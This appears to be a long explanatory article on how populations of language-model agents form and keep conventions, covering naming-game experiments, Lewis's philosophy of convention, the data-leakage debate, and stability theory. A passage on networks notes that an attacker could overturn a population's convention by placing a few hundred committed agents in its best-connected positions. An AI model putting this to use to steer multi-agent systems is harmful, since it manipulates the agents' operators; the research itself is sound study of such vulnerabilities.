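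Two of the newer models in this test, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed narrow majorities perfectly at every size, and DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. Itkin concludes that these three models have no critical size, and estimates a critical size of about 900 agents for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B.

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because they measure different limits. Itkin's limit is the group size at which β falls to 1 and the majority disappears, while De Marzo and colleagues' limit is the size at which unanimity becomes impractical. For DeepSeek, with β fixed at 1.9, a group of any size would keep a majority of about 97 per cent, but unanimity would become impractical beyond roughly 45 agents. Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups.

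A more serious problem for the perception explanation is that the models tested could identify the majority almost as well in long lists as in short ones. De Marzo and colleagues had already asked their models to name the more frequent letter in a sequence. When the split was close, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84 per cent of the time with 51 letters and 80 per cent with 501. GPT-4 Turbo was right about 75 per cent of the time at both lengths, although it followed majorities far more strongly in the main experiment. The researchers therefore attributed the fall in β to the social nature of the prompt. In Itkin's own check, GPT-4o also did not get worse as the list grew when it was asked only which opinion was more common.

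One explanation that fits all of these results is that the older models could find a narrow majority when asked to, but did not reliably do so when asked which opinion they wanted to support. Giving them the count meant they no longer had to work out the majority themselves. If this is right, the critical size depends on how the harness presents the other agents' choices as well as on the model, and a developer could raise it by adding one line with the count to the prompt.

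### Mixed groups and opinions with content

In all these experiments, every agent in a group runs on the same model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed 12 agents running on a larger model with 12 on a smaller one from the same family, and gave each set a different starting label. The smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the larger model's label, while the larger model's agents moved much less. When three models of similar size from different families shared a group, their shares of the wins were much closer, at 39, 36 and 25 per cent. A single β cannot describe a group that mixes larger and smaller models in this way, because the outcome depends on which agents hold the majority opinion as well as how many do.

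The magnet comparison also works less well when opinions are more than labels. Classical theories of consensus assume that people who listen to one another end up within the range of opinions they have heard. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that this fails for populations of language-model agents, whose opinions can drift outside that range in a direction particular to the model. Populations of four of the eight models came to agree confidently on false claims, however the researchers connected the agents. When agents can only choose between two letters, their opinions cannot drift outside those options, which is partly why one number describes the behaviour so well.

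A more complex magnetic model may cover some of these cases. *Physics of Agents* (2026) distinguishes concordant connections, which pull agents together, from discordant ones, which can hold two camps apart. The concordant pull was stronger in all four models the study fitted, so social pressure favoured consensus. But which consensus a group reached also depended on pressures specific to each agent.

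### How group size alone can change the outcome

Agents can agree without seeing the whole group. In the naming game, they meet in pairs and learn only from their own encounters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which the journal PNAS published in August 2026, Flint, Aiello and colleagues used this game to find out what changes when only the number of agents varies.

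In each encounter, two randomly picked agents each choose one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each then sees what the other chose. An agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt says that each player's objective is to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention the wider population, so nothing directs the agents towards a common word.

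Running a language model for every choice would have made large groups too expensive to simulate. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters has only 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers obtained each model's probability of choosing either word in every state and simulated the agents by drawing from these probabilities. As a check, described in Flint and colleagues' 2025 preprint, they compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 direct answers for each of 64 memory states. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, and about three would do so by chance.

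They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) on 11 pairs of words, which they chose because language models are known to treat such words unequally. An agent's individual bias is its preference when its memory is empty. The collective bias is the share of populations that settle on each word. In 1,000 simulated populations of 24 agents for each combination, the two biases differed in three ways:

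- **Amplification.** Llama and GPT-4o agents started with a leaning towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on it more often than that leaning would suggest.
- **Creation.** Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed populations that favoured "gay".

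The direction also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly identical leanings across all four models, but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

These biases became stronger as the population grew. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 0.599 with three agents, 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from two agents (Llama, with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ, with "Black" and "White"). Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more.

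Agents can show no bias when their memories are empty and still develop one later, because a test with an empty memory measures only the first choice. In an invented example, agents choose evenly between two words at first, but choose "African" 55 per cent of the time after a failed match. Each failed match then slightly favours "African", so more agents remember it and become more likely to choose it again. In a group of three, either word can take over by chance before this bias has much effect. In a group of 1,000, chance differences largely average out, but the bias remains. A group can also settle on the word its agents initially disfavoured, if their reactions to their memories outweigh their initial preference.

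Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with an equation for *x*ₖ, the share of agents in memory state *k*:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term is the rate at which agents leave state *k* as they acquire new memories. The second is the rate at which agents enter state *k*, summed over all pairs of states. An agent in state *i* meets one in state *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the meeting puts the first agent in state *k*. This equation has no randomness left, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

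For most combinations of model and words, the equation has two resting points, one for each word, where every agent chooses it. Sometimes only the favoured word's resting point is stable. In other cases both are, but a population with empty memories starts in the favoured word's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to unanimity on that word. Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" were an exception. Neither resting point is stable for them, and large populations remained mixed.

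Larger groups of older models found it harder to agree in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, while larger groups in the naming game became more predictable. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns whether a group agrees at all and the second concerns which word it agrees on. The agents' tasks also differ. An agent in the first experiment has to read a list that grows with the group, while an agent in the naming game has five encounters to consider regardless of group size.

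The naming-game results also make it harder to detect self-organisation by comparing separate populations. Every population can settle on the same word even if the agents did not prefer it at the start. Populations of 1,000 GPT-4o agents settled on "African" practically every time, though individual agents had no preference for it.

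## How conventions arise between agents

When all the agents in a naming game population settle on the same word, such as "African", they may have formed a convention or may only share a habit. Only a convention gives a newcomer a reason to use the word too.

### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gave the definition that most later work starts from. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy.

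Lewis begins with coordination problems like the one in the corridor, but solving them doesn't always require people to act alike. Two people rowing a boat have to keep the same rhythm, while campers looking for firewood do best if each goes in a different direction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the refined version of the definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if:

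1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that no more than one person fails to;
5. everyone would feel the same way about some rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, if that one had caught on instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

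Keeping left in a corridor meets the first two conditions if people do it and expect one another to. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions. The third condition excludes situations where people's interests conflict badly. The fifth requires conventions to be arbitrary, as this one is, since keeping right would have worked too.

The fourth condition requires more than a Nash equilibrium. Lewis imagines partygoers who want to dress like the majority but would also enjoy having a few oddly dressed guests to sneer at. When everyone dresses alike, nobody gains by changing their own clothes, so this is an equilibrium. But they each wish somebody else would change, so it isn't a convention.

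Conventions tend to sustain themselves, as keeping left in a corridor does. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. New residents heard about the rule or learned it from experience, and it lasted for about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped.

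### Habits, agreements and norms

A driver who keeps right in the United States would move to the left if all the other drivers did. A habit, unlike a convention, does not depend on what other people do. People would go on eating and sleeping even if everyone else stopped.

A convention can start with an agreement, but it does not need one. Lewis describes four campers who get tired of searching the same ground for firewood and agree that each will always take a particular direction. At first they may stick to this because they promised. Years later they have forgotten the promise, and Thomas, who never heard of it, has replaced one of them. The agreement has by then become a convention, and each camper, including Thomas, keeps to his direction because that is how he gets the ground to himself.

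A norm is a shared standard whose breach people disapprove of or punish. Many conventions are also norms. Police in the United States punish people for driving on the left, but Lewis points out that the fines make little difference, because a sensible driver would drive on the left if everyone else did, even if the police punished it. He thought conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against their own interests and frustrates other people's expectations.

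The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis's account ties conventions too loosely to what people should do. She thinks this "should" is part of what a convention is, and that a convention can exist even if few people follow it. Her example is a social circle where people ought to send thank-you notes after dinner but seldom do. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention. His narrower notion is more useful for AI agents, because researchers can test whether agents match one another without also testing whether they disapprove of those that don't.

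### Rules that come from training

Suppose ten agents all write dates with the year first because their underlying model learned to do so in training. They meet Lewis's first condition. We could test whether they meet the fourth and fifth by moving one of them into a group that writes the day first and giving it a task in which mismatched dates cause errors. If it still puts the year first, its behaviour never depended on the others, and the ten agents shared a habit rather than a convention. Lewis similarly says that a child who speaks correctly without any reason for doing so conforms to the convention but is not a party to it.

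If the agent switches to writing the day first, training gave it a starting point but no longer explains why it writes as it does. The firewood story shows that a regularity can become a convention however it started. So a rule that agents learned in training may well be a convention if they keep to it because the others do, but not if they follow it only because of their training.

Tyler Burge, another critic of Lewis, would relax the definition in a way that makes it easier for AI agents to meet. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that they still speak it by convention, because they have that language through historical accident and could have learned another with similar effort. On this view, an agent need not know that an alternative exists. But its behaviour must still depend on what the others do, so the result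 of the date test would be the same.

In an intermediate case, training makes agents tend to match their partners but does not determine what they match on. The naming game is a good way to study this case.

### The naming game step by step

The rules are the same as those Flint and colleagues used to study group size. Agents are paired at random and each choose a name, gaining 100 points each if the names match and losing 50 if they don't. The list can contain more than two names. After each encounter, an agent records both choices and the result in its memory, dropping the oldest record if the memory is full. As in the corridor, an agent's best choice is the one its partner is most likely to make.

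Here is a short run with four agents and two names, Q and M.

| Encounter | Choices | Points each | What they choose next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Q, B: M | −50 | A switches to M, B to Q |
| 2 | A: M, C: M | +100 | Both keep M |
| 3 | B: Q, D: M | −50 | B switches back to M, D to Q |
| 4 | A: M, B: M | +100 | Both keep M |
| 5 | A: M, D: Q | −50 | A keeps M, D switches back to M |
| 6 | C: M, D: M | +100 | Both keep M |

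After six encounters all four agents are choosing M, though none has seen the whole group's choices. The run is invented, but with one or two memories, each agent makes the choice that agents running on Llama 3.1 made most often with those memories. With three or more, it chooses the name its partners have most often used with it, which is why A keeps M after the failure in encounter 5.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had people play the naming game. A single convention emerged when group members met at random, but not when they were arranged in a line of neighbours or in a random network with four neighbours each.

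### Four models and ten letters

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the game. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model, with a list of ten letters and a memory of five encounters. The prompt described a game between two players. The program shuffled the list each time to stop agents from favouring whichever letter came first.

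At first most encounters failed and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter became dominant. Populations running on three of the four models had a shared convention by round 15, with each agent having one or two encounters per round. Populations running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

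When the agents could choose from all 26 letters, though, the populations always settled on "A", which the agents strongly preferred even before interacting. Their common training explains much of that agreement. To see what interaction adds, Ashery and colleagues looked for a pair of names between which an agent with an empty memory had no clear preference. The letters Q and M met this condition for all four models.

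| Model | Agents choosing M with an empty memory | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The individual agents had no measurable preference, yet the Llama populations nearly always chose M. Ashery and colleagues report such a collective bias for every model, but the evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

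The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the agents' third choice. After one success, an agent repeated its letter 99 per cent of the time, and after one failure it switched 97 per cent of the time. Until then, agents treated the two letters almost alike. But among agents that had failed once with each letter, those that had just tried M chose it again 55 per cent of the time, while those that had just tried Q chose it again only 15 per cent of the time. Overall, 56 per cent of third choices were M, and further encounters amplified this small lead.

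The Llama results fit poorly with Lewis's fifth condition, because it is hard to call an outcome arbitrary if M wins 40 times out of 40. Cailin O'Connor, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely each outcome was to emerge. If we use entropy as a rough measure, the Claude populations' conventions fit the condition best, at 0.93 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. The entropy is 0.47 bits for Llama 2 and 0 for the other two.

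### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly the agents held their conventions. They filled every agent's memory with successful encounters on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. They counted a convention as overturned once 95 per cent of recent encounters succeeded on the new letter. The study's supplement gives the smallest minorities that overturned a convention.

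| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Smaller minorities left the population mixed. In a 2018 experiment, Centola and colleagues found a threshold of 25 per cent among people, and theoretical models predict one between 10 and 40 per cent. Claude's threshold was closest to the human one. These thresholds are coarse, because one agent in 24 is 4 per cent of the population and the researchers ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama 3. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three encounters, so a few meetings with a committed agent could erase their record of the old convention.

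A population of Llama 3.1 agents that all used Q switched to M with no committed agents. Universal use was not enough to keep them using Q, so Q was not a convention in any useful sense. Passaro and colleagues found the same instability in simulated populations of 10,000 Llama 3.1 agents. Populations that started out agreed on "her" rather than "his", or "short" rather than "tall", did not stay agreed, even though no agents were pushing for the alternative.

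### Are the agents remembering the answer?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing what they learned from it. If so, the experiment shows what is in the training data but little about how societies of agents form conventions.

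Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules from the experiment and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg say that changing the letters to strange symbols would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game.

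Barrie and Törnberg also have a simpler objection, which is that a rule in the experiment's code makes agreement trivial. They found that the code uses the same rule as the classic naming game, which has no language models. In that game, each agent keeps a list of words, and when two agents succeed with a word, they delete all their others.

The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered both points in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They defend pruning as a standard part of the game and add that agreement within pairs can hinder wider agreement, since different pairs settle on different words. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) provides better evidence against the objection to pruning. Its agents chose from all ten letters at every encounter, with nothing deleted,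 and within about 200 encounters the typical population of 16 was using three letters or fewer.

On training data, the reply makes four main points:

- The options are equivalent, so knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter will win.
- When the researchers asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. The models' advice to lock in the first successful choice would prevent a population from agreeing if the agents followed it rigidly.
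- A population reciting a known ending would ignore committed minorities, but these populations changed course.
- The spontaneous switch from Q to M occurred in Llama 3.1 and not in the other models, and it is not something a textbook would predict.

These points count heavily against one version of the objection, that the agents recall how the game ends and act it out. They count less against another version, that the agents have learned a rule for playing it, such as "repeat what worked, and otherwise copy your partner". Agents following that rule could converge without knowing that a population exists, and a committed minority could win them over. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may draw on some such knowledge and say this would not be a problem.

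They are right about self-organisation. If training supplies the rule and the encounters determine the letter, interaction has still produced the order, just as swimmers who learned long ago to avoid collisions can still organise a pool. The agents' prior knowledge would be a problem for anyone using them as evidence of how people without such knowledge form conventions. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note a similar problem with human participants, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

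The cleanest way to separate recall from learning during the game would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, but with everything about coordination games and conventions removed for one copy. If populations of each copy converge equally well, the agents do not need to remember the literature. If only the informed copy converges, Barrie and Törnberg are right that recall explains the convergence. They ask for either this kind of control over the training data or a completely new game.

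A test that needs fewer resources could use sparse autoencoders, which they also suggest. These break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Researchers could look for features that respond to descriptions of coordination games and suppress them while the agents play. It would be difficult to suppress knowledge of the game without also damaging the model's ability to read its own record.

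Language models that have read about conventions evidently do not form them in every setting. The 2025 paper *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* tested models on reference games, in which one player repeatedly describes items for another to identify. People gradually settle on short names for the items, but none of the ordinary models tested did so over six repetitions. They often wrote longer messages and introduced new words for the same item. Further training aimed at forming conventions made the models' messages shorter and more consistent.

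Agents may settle on a convention more easily in the naming game because it gives them a short list of options, a score and a record of what their partners chose. Agents that talk freely about their work have none of these unless somebody provides them, so they may not develop shared shorthand as quickly as the Llama agents settled on M.

### How memory and networks change the outcome

In all the experiments by Ashery and colleagues, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in fixed networks, where each could meet only three neighbours. They tested eight networks with memory lengths of two, five and ten encounters, running each combination 18 times with 1,600 encounters per run.

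Four of the networks were well mixed, with short paths between any two agents. The other four had tight clusters or long paths. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call the first group decentralised and the second centralised, although every agent in both has the same number of neighbours. They counted a population as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rose noticeably above its final level.

| | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
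|---|---|---|
| **Well-mixed networks:** encounters before settling | 419 | 615 |
| **Clustered networks:** encounters before settling | 926 | 190 |
| **Well-mixed networks:** matches at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| **Clustered networks:** matches at the end | 94.2% | 89.1% |

A longer memory made the well-mixed populations settle more slowly and the clustered ones almost five times faster. However, the clustered populations with long memories settled into several local conventions rather than agreeing on one, and stayed there. In both kinds of network, longer memories left more letters in use at the end, and more stayed in use in clustered networks than in well-mixed ones.

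Most encounters can produce a match even when the population is divided in this way. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 links. If two clusters use different letters and only two links connect them, the other 22 links still produce matches, so 92 per cent of encounters succeed even though the population has not agreed on a letter. The failures fall mainly on the agents that connect the clusters, because their neighbours use different letters. In all eight networks, agents in such positions succeeded less often than the rest, and the gap was larger with memories of five or ten than with a memory of two.

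An agent with a long memory continues to use old evidence. In a cluster, where its neighbours mostly use the same letter, the old evidence agrees with the new, so the agent commits to a letter sooner. In a well-mixed network, the agent may still favour letters that its neighbours have stopped using.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how the agents choose. Under fictitious play, an agent predicts its partner's choice from what partners have recently chosen, and picks the best reply. Under reinforcement learning, it picks the choice that has earned it the most points. If an agent chooses M and its partner chooses Y, fictitious play favours Y next time, while reinforcement learning only makes M less favoured. Fictitious play fitted the choices better at every memory length. Lewis's definition requires this kind of dependence on expectations, and the majority force measures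 something similar when agents can see the whole group.

All the agents in this study ran on one rather old model. When the researchers showed 240 of its decisions to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, these models made the same choice about 95 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. This suggests that several models share the rule for choosing. But small differences can add up over hundreds of encounters, as the Q and M results showed, and nobody repeated the full runs with the other models.

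### Larger networks and well-placed minorities

Populations can agree on a convention even in sparse networks. Passaro and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents choosing between two words, using the stored probabilities from the group-size study by Flint and colleagues. Agents with only four neighbours each still agreed in most cases, though for one model they took up to 12 times as long as when everyone could meet. These networks were random, so they had few of the tight clusters that protect local conventions, and agents choosing between two words can split into fewer rival groups than agents choosing among ten letters.

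For one pair of words, "young" and "old", Llama agents in these populations never agreed when everyone could meet, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours. They again failed to agree when the researchers kept four neighbours per agent but reshuffled them before every encounter, so the agents needed to meet the same partners repeatedly.

The network can also change which word becomes the convention. GPT-4o populations choosing between "she" and "he" almost always settled on "she" when any two agents could meet. When each agent had four neighbours, 71 per cent of populations of 1,000 settled on "he", as did all populations of 100,000. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement.

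Position matters much more to a committed minority. Passaro and colleagues compared three ways of placing committed agents in a population of 10,000, using the most uneven network, where a few agents have very many connections. To overturn a convention, the minority typically had to make up 3 per cent of the population if it held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if it held random positions, and 35 per cent if it held the least-connected ones. An attacker could therefore overturn a convention with a few hundred committed agents in the best-connected positions, without tampering with any existing agent or hiding instructions in messages.

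In 27 of the tests, the committed agents had to make up at least 95 per cent of the population to overturn the convention. An agent that keeps using a word when most of its partners use another is no longer doing what works best for it, and by Lewis's standard it seems to be acting more from habit than from convention.

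## What makes a pattern stable

In the naming game, a population of Llama 3.1 agents that all used the name M kept using it unless a large committed minority pushed for Q. When all the agents started with Q, they drifted to M without any push. Whether a pattern lasts depends on what happens after something disturbs it, which dynamical systems theory describes in exact terms.

### Attractors and their basins

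A fixed point is a state that stays the same once the system is in it. When β = 1.5, the equation for the two-letter experiment, d*m*/d*t* = tanh(β*m*) − *m*, has three fixed points, which are the even split, a majority of about 93 per cent for one option, and a majority of the same size for the other.

A cycle is a sequence of states that a system repeats, as when two agents take turns going first. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites work showing that when a language model paraphrases a text repeatedly, the text settles into a cycle of two versions.

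An attractor is a fixed point or cycle to which the system returns after small disturbances. When β is 1.5, the two large majorities are attractors, but the even split is not, because the slightest lead grows. Suppose someone changes the opinions of five agents in a group of 50, so that *m* falls from 0.86 to 0.66. The agents' choices then average 0.76, so *m* climbs back towards 0.86.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up at that attractor. Here the boundary between the two basins is the even split. If a disturbance pushes the group across this boundary, the group stays on the other side even after the disturbance ends, an effect called hysteresis.

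A dynamical pattern is stable if it persists while its parts move or are replaced, as a whirlpool keeps its shape while water flows through it. The 93 per cent majority is another example. A group of 50 usually has three or four dissenters, but each agent makes a new choice at every turn, so the same agents rarely dissent for long.

The equation leaves out chance, which matters in any real group. Given enough time, a large enough run of coincidences will carry the group across the boundary. A state is called metastable if it lasts a very long time but chance will eventually end it.

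A pattern can face at least three kinds of disturbance:

- noise, when agents occasionally depart from the pattern, independently of one another;
- deliberate deviation by a committed minority;
- turnover.

Resistance to one of these does not guarantee resistance to the others.

### How long chance takes to overturn a majority

In a group with β = 1.5, about 93 per cent of agents usually support the same option. For the group to switch, that support has to fall to 50 per cent, even though every agent is more likely to choose the majority option. This requires about 21 more agents than usual to dissent at the same time in a group of 50, and about 86 more in a group of 200.

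The Curie-Weiss model turns this into a waiting time. It assigns a height to each value of *m*, as in Haken's picture of a ball in a valley. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) gives the formula, which without any bias is

*F*(*m*) = −*m*²/2 + *I*(*m*)/β

*I*(*m*) = ½(1 + *m*) ln(1 + *m*) + ½(1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*)

The first term makes lopsided states lower, because agents follow the majority. The second makes them higher, because there are far fewer ways to arrange opinions lopsidedly than evenly. When β is above 1, the result is two valleys, at *m*\* and −*m*\*, with a hill between them at 0. The scaled height of the hill is

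Δ = β[*F*(0) − *F*(*m*\*)]

With β = 1.5 and *m*\* = 0.86, Δ is about 0.115. The average wait before a group of *N* agents crosses the hill grows roughly as exp(*N*Δ). This factor is about 300 for 50 agents and 10 billion for 200, and it doubles with every six extra agents. *Sharp asymptotics for metastability in the random field Curie-Weiss model* (2008) extends the result to magnets whose spins have individual biases.

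The full formula also has a multiplier that depends on how sharply the valley and the hill curve, as *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (2019) explains. For β = 1.5, the multiplier is about 11 turns per agent. If each agent took one turn a minute, a group of 50 would switch sides after about two and a half days on average, and a group of 200 after about 200,000 years.

| β | Δ | Factor for 50 agents | Factor for 200 agents |
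|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.024 | 3 | 120 |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 300 | 10 billion |
| 2.0 | 0.327 | 12 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Each row holds β fixed, but for most of the models that De Marzo and colleagues tested, β fell as the group grew. If it fell from 1.5 at 50 agents to 1.2 at 200, the factor would drop from 300 to 120, and the larger group would be less stable. For the newer models whose β stays level or rises, large groups should be very stable. Nobody has checked this directly in the two-letter experiment. The researchers measured how long agreement takes to form, but they stopped each run when the agents agreed or the time ran out, so they didn't measure how long agreement lasts.

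A slight shared bias can make one majority much less stable than the other. With β = 1.5 and a bias *h* of 0.1 towards the first option, the valley on that side gets deeper and the other gets shallower. The climb out of a majority is now 0.271 for the favoured option and only 0.016 for the other. For 200 agents, the factor for the disfavoured majority falls from 10 billion to about 26. Physicists often reserve the word "metastable" for the shallower valley. A similar effect may explain why the Llama agents abandoned Q, though they were playing a different game.

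The calculation also assumes that agents depart from the pattern independently. If a developer changes the model or the prompt for all 200 agents at once, they may all switch together, in which case the size of the group does not protect the pattern.

### Deviation and turnover

If 20 agents in the same group of 200 are committed to the minority option and always choose it, the others no longer have a stable majority to return to, because the equation *m* = 0.9 tanh(1.5*m*) − 0.1 has no positive solution. The group switches to that option within a few dozen turns per agent. At one turn a minute, this takes about an hour, compared with 200,000 years for a switch by chance.

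For turnover, suppose that newcomers arrive with a random opinion and replace a share *r* of the group in the time that each agent takes one turn. They dilute the majority until they take their own first turn, so

d*m*/d*t* = tanh(β*m*) − (1 + *r*)*m*

A majority can now last only if β is greater than 1 + *r*. With β = 1.5 and a tenth of the group replaced each turn, the majority shrinks from 93 to 86 per cent but survives indefinitely. If more than half the group were replaced each turn, the majority would disappear. So a pattern can outlast its members fairly easily, provided that newcomers see the others' choices and stay long enough to act on them. If everyone is replaced at once, the newcomers have nothing to follow unless some record of the old choices remains.

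### Rare errors and the convention that wins

A population that makes occasional errors will eventually follow every convention open to it. Two papers in *Econometrica* examine which one it will follow most of the time. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful strategies spread but random "mutations" never stop. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players know only part of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to it, and sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, these players typically follow one convention almost all the time.

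Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, calls such a convention stochastically stable. Let ε be the probability of an error. For any ε above zero, the population spends a definite share of its time in each state over the long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as ε does.

*History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 1998) analyses a game that shows how this works. We can read it as a choice between working jointly with a partner and working alone. The numbers are the payoffs to the agent choosing the row.

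| | Partner works jointly | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Works jointly** | 5 | 0 |
| **Works alone** | 4 | 2 |

"Everyone works jointly" and "everyone works alone" are both conventions, and the payoff from joint work is more than twice as high. But joint work is the better choice for an agent only if more than two thirds of the population does it. An agent that knew nothing about its partner and assumed even odds would expect a payoff of 2.5 from joint work and 3 from working alone. Working alone is therefore "risk dominant", and it has the larger basin of attraction.

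Suppose ten agents choose each round between working jointly and working alone. Each makes the best reply to the last round's choices, but picks the other option by mistake 1 per cent of the time. If they all work jointly, four simultaneous errors reduce joint work to 60 per cent, and the best reply in the next round is to work alone. This happens about once in 500,000 rounds. Switching from working alone to working jointly takes seven simultaneous errors, which happens about once in 860 billion rounds. The population spends nearly all its time working alone, the less rewarding convention, because it takes more errors to leave.

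Errors don't always favour the worse convention. In Young's 1996 paper, couples have to agree on who owns their property. A sole owner gets 5 and the other partner 1, joint owners get 3 each, and both get nothing if they disagree. If the convention is that women are sole owners, men would start demanding sole ownership once a sixth of women conceded it by mistake. Joint ownership gives way only if three eighths of one sex make errors. It is stochastically stable because neither sex is dissatisfied enough to leave it easily. Young proves that in games where any mismatch leaves both sides with nothing, the stable conventions are efficient and roughly maximise the payoff of the worst-off group. In Sandholm's game, working alone wins because a player who does so still gets something when the partner does not match.

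Sandholm doubts that such predictions matter in practice. If any agent can meet any other, the wait for enough simultaneous errors grows exponentially with the size of the population, as in the magnet. For populations of even moderate size, the best prediction is that they will keep whichever convention came first.

A large population does not protect a good convention if its agents interact only with a few neighbours. In a ring, for example, each agent works with the one on either side. An agent with one neighbour that works jointly and one that works alone gets 2.5 on average from joint work and 3 from working alone, so it works alone. If all the agents are working jointly and two adjacent ones switch to working alone by mistake, they keep each other working alone, their outer neighbours follow, and the change spreads round the ring. Two errors are enough whether the ring has ten agents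 or ten thousand. The reverse change is practically impossible, since an agent works jointly only if both its neighbours do.

The theory's prediction also depends on how often errors happen and whether agents make them independently. Suppose the ten agents make errors 10 per cent of the time when everyone works alone, but still 1 per cent when everyone works jointly. Joint work would then last more than four times as long as working alone, reversing the prediction. Unequal error rates are likely in language models, because training can make them favour one option over another. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that the theory can be unrealistic where players may act as a coalition. Agents that exchange messages could agree to try joint work together, without waiting for seven errors.

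Sandholm lists newcomers who don't know the convention as one source of errors. Turnover can therefore help overturn a convention if newcomers arrive together, even though each would soon have learned it.

### Do debates between models have attractors?

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in open-ended conversation. Two agents spent 20 turns debating one of 20 topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, with one assigned to support a position and the other to oppose it. Both agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play. Seven models took part in both settings, and an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in self-play, in ten-turn debates.

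The researchers converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the conversations ended. When each model debated a copy of itself, the debates started out similar across models but moved towards a region typical of each model. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model. The models also separated when both agents had a neutral role, so the assigned positions did not cause the differences.

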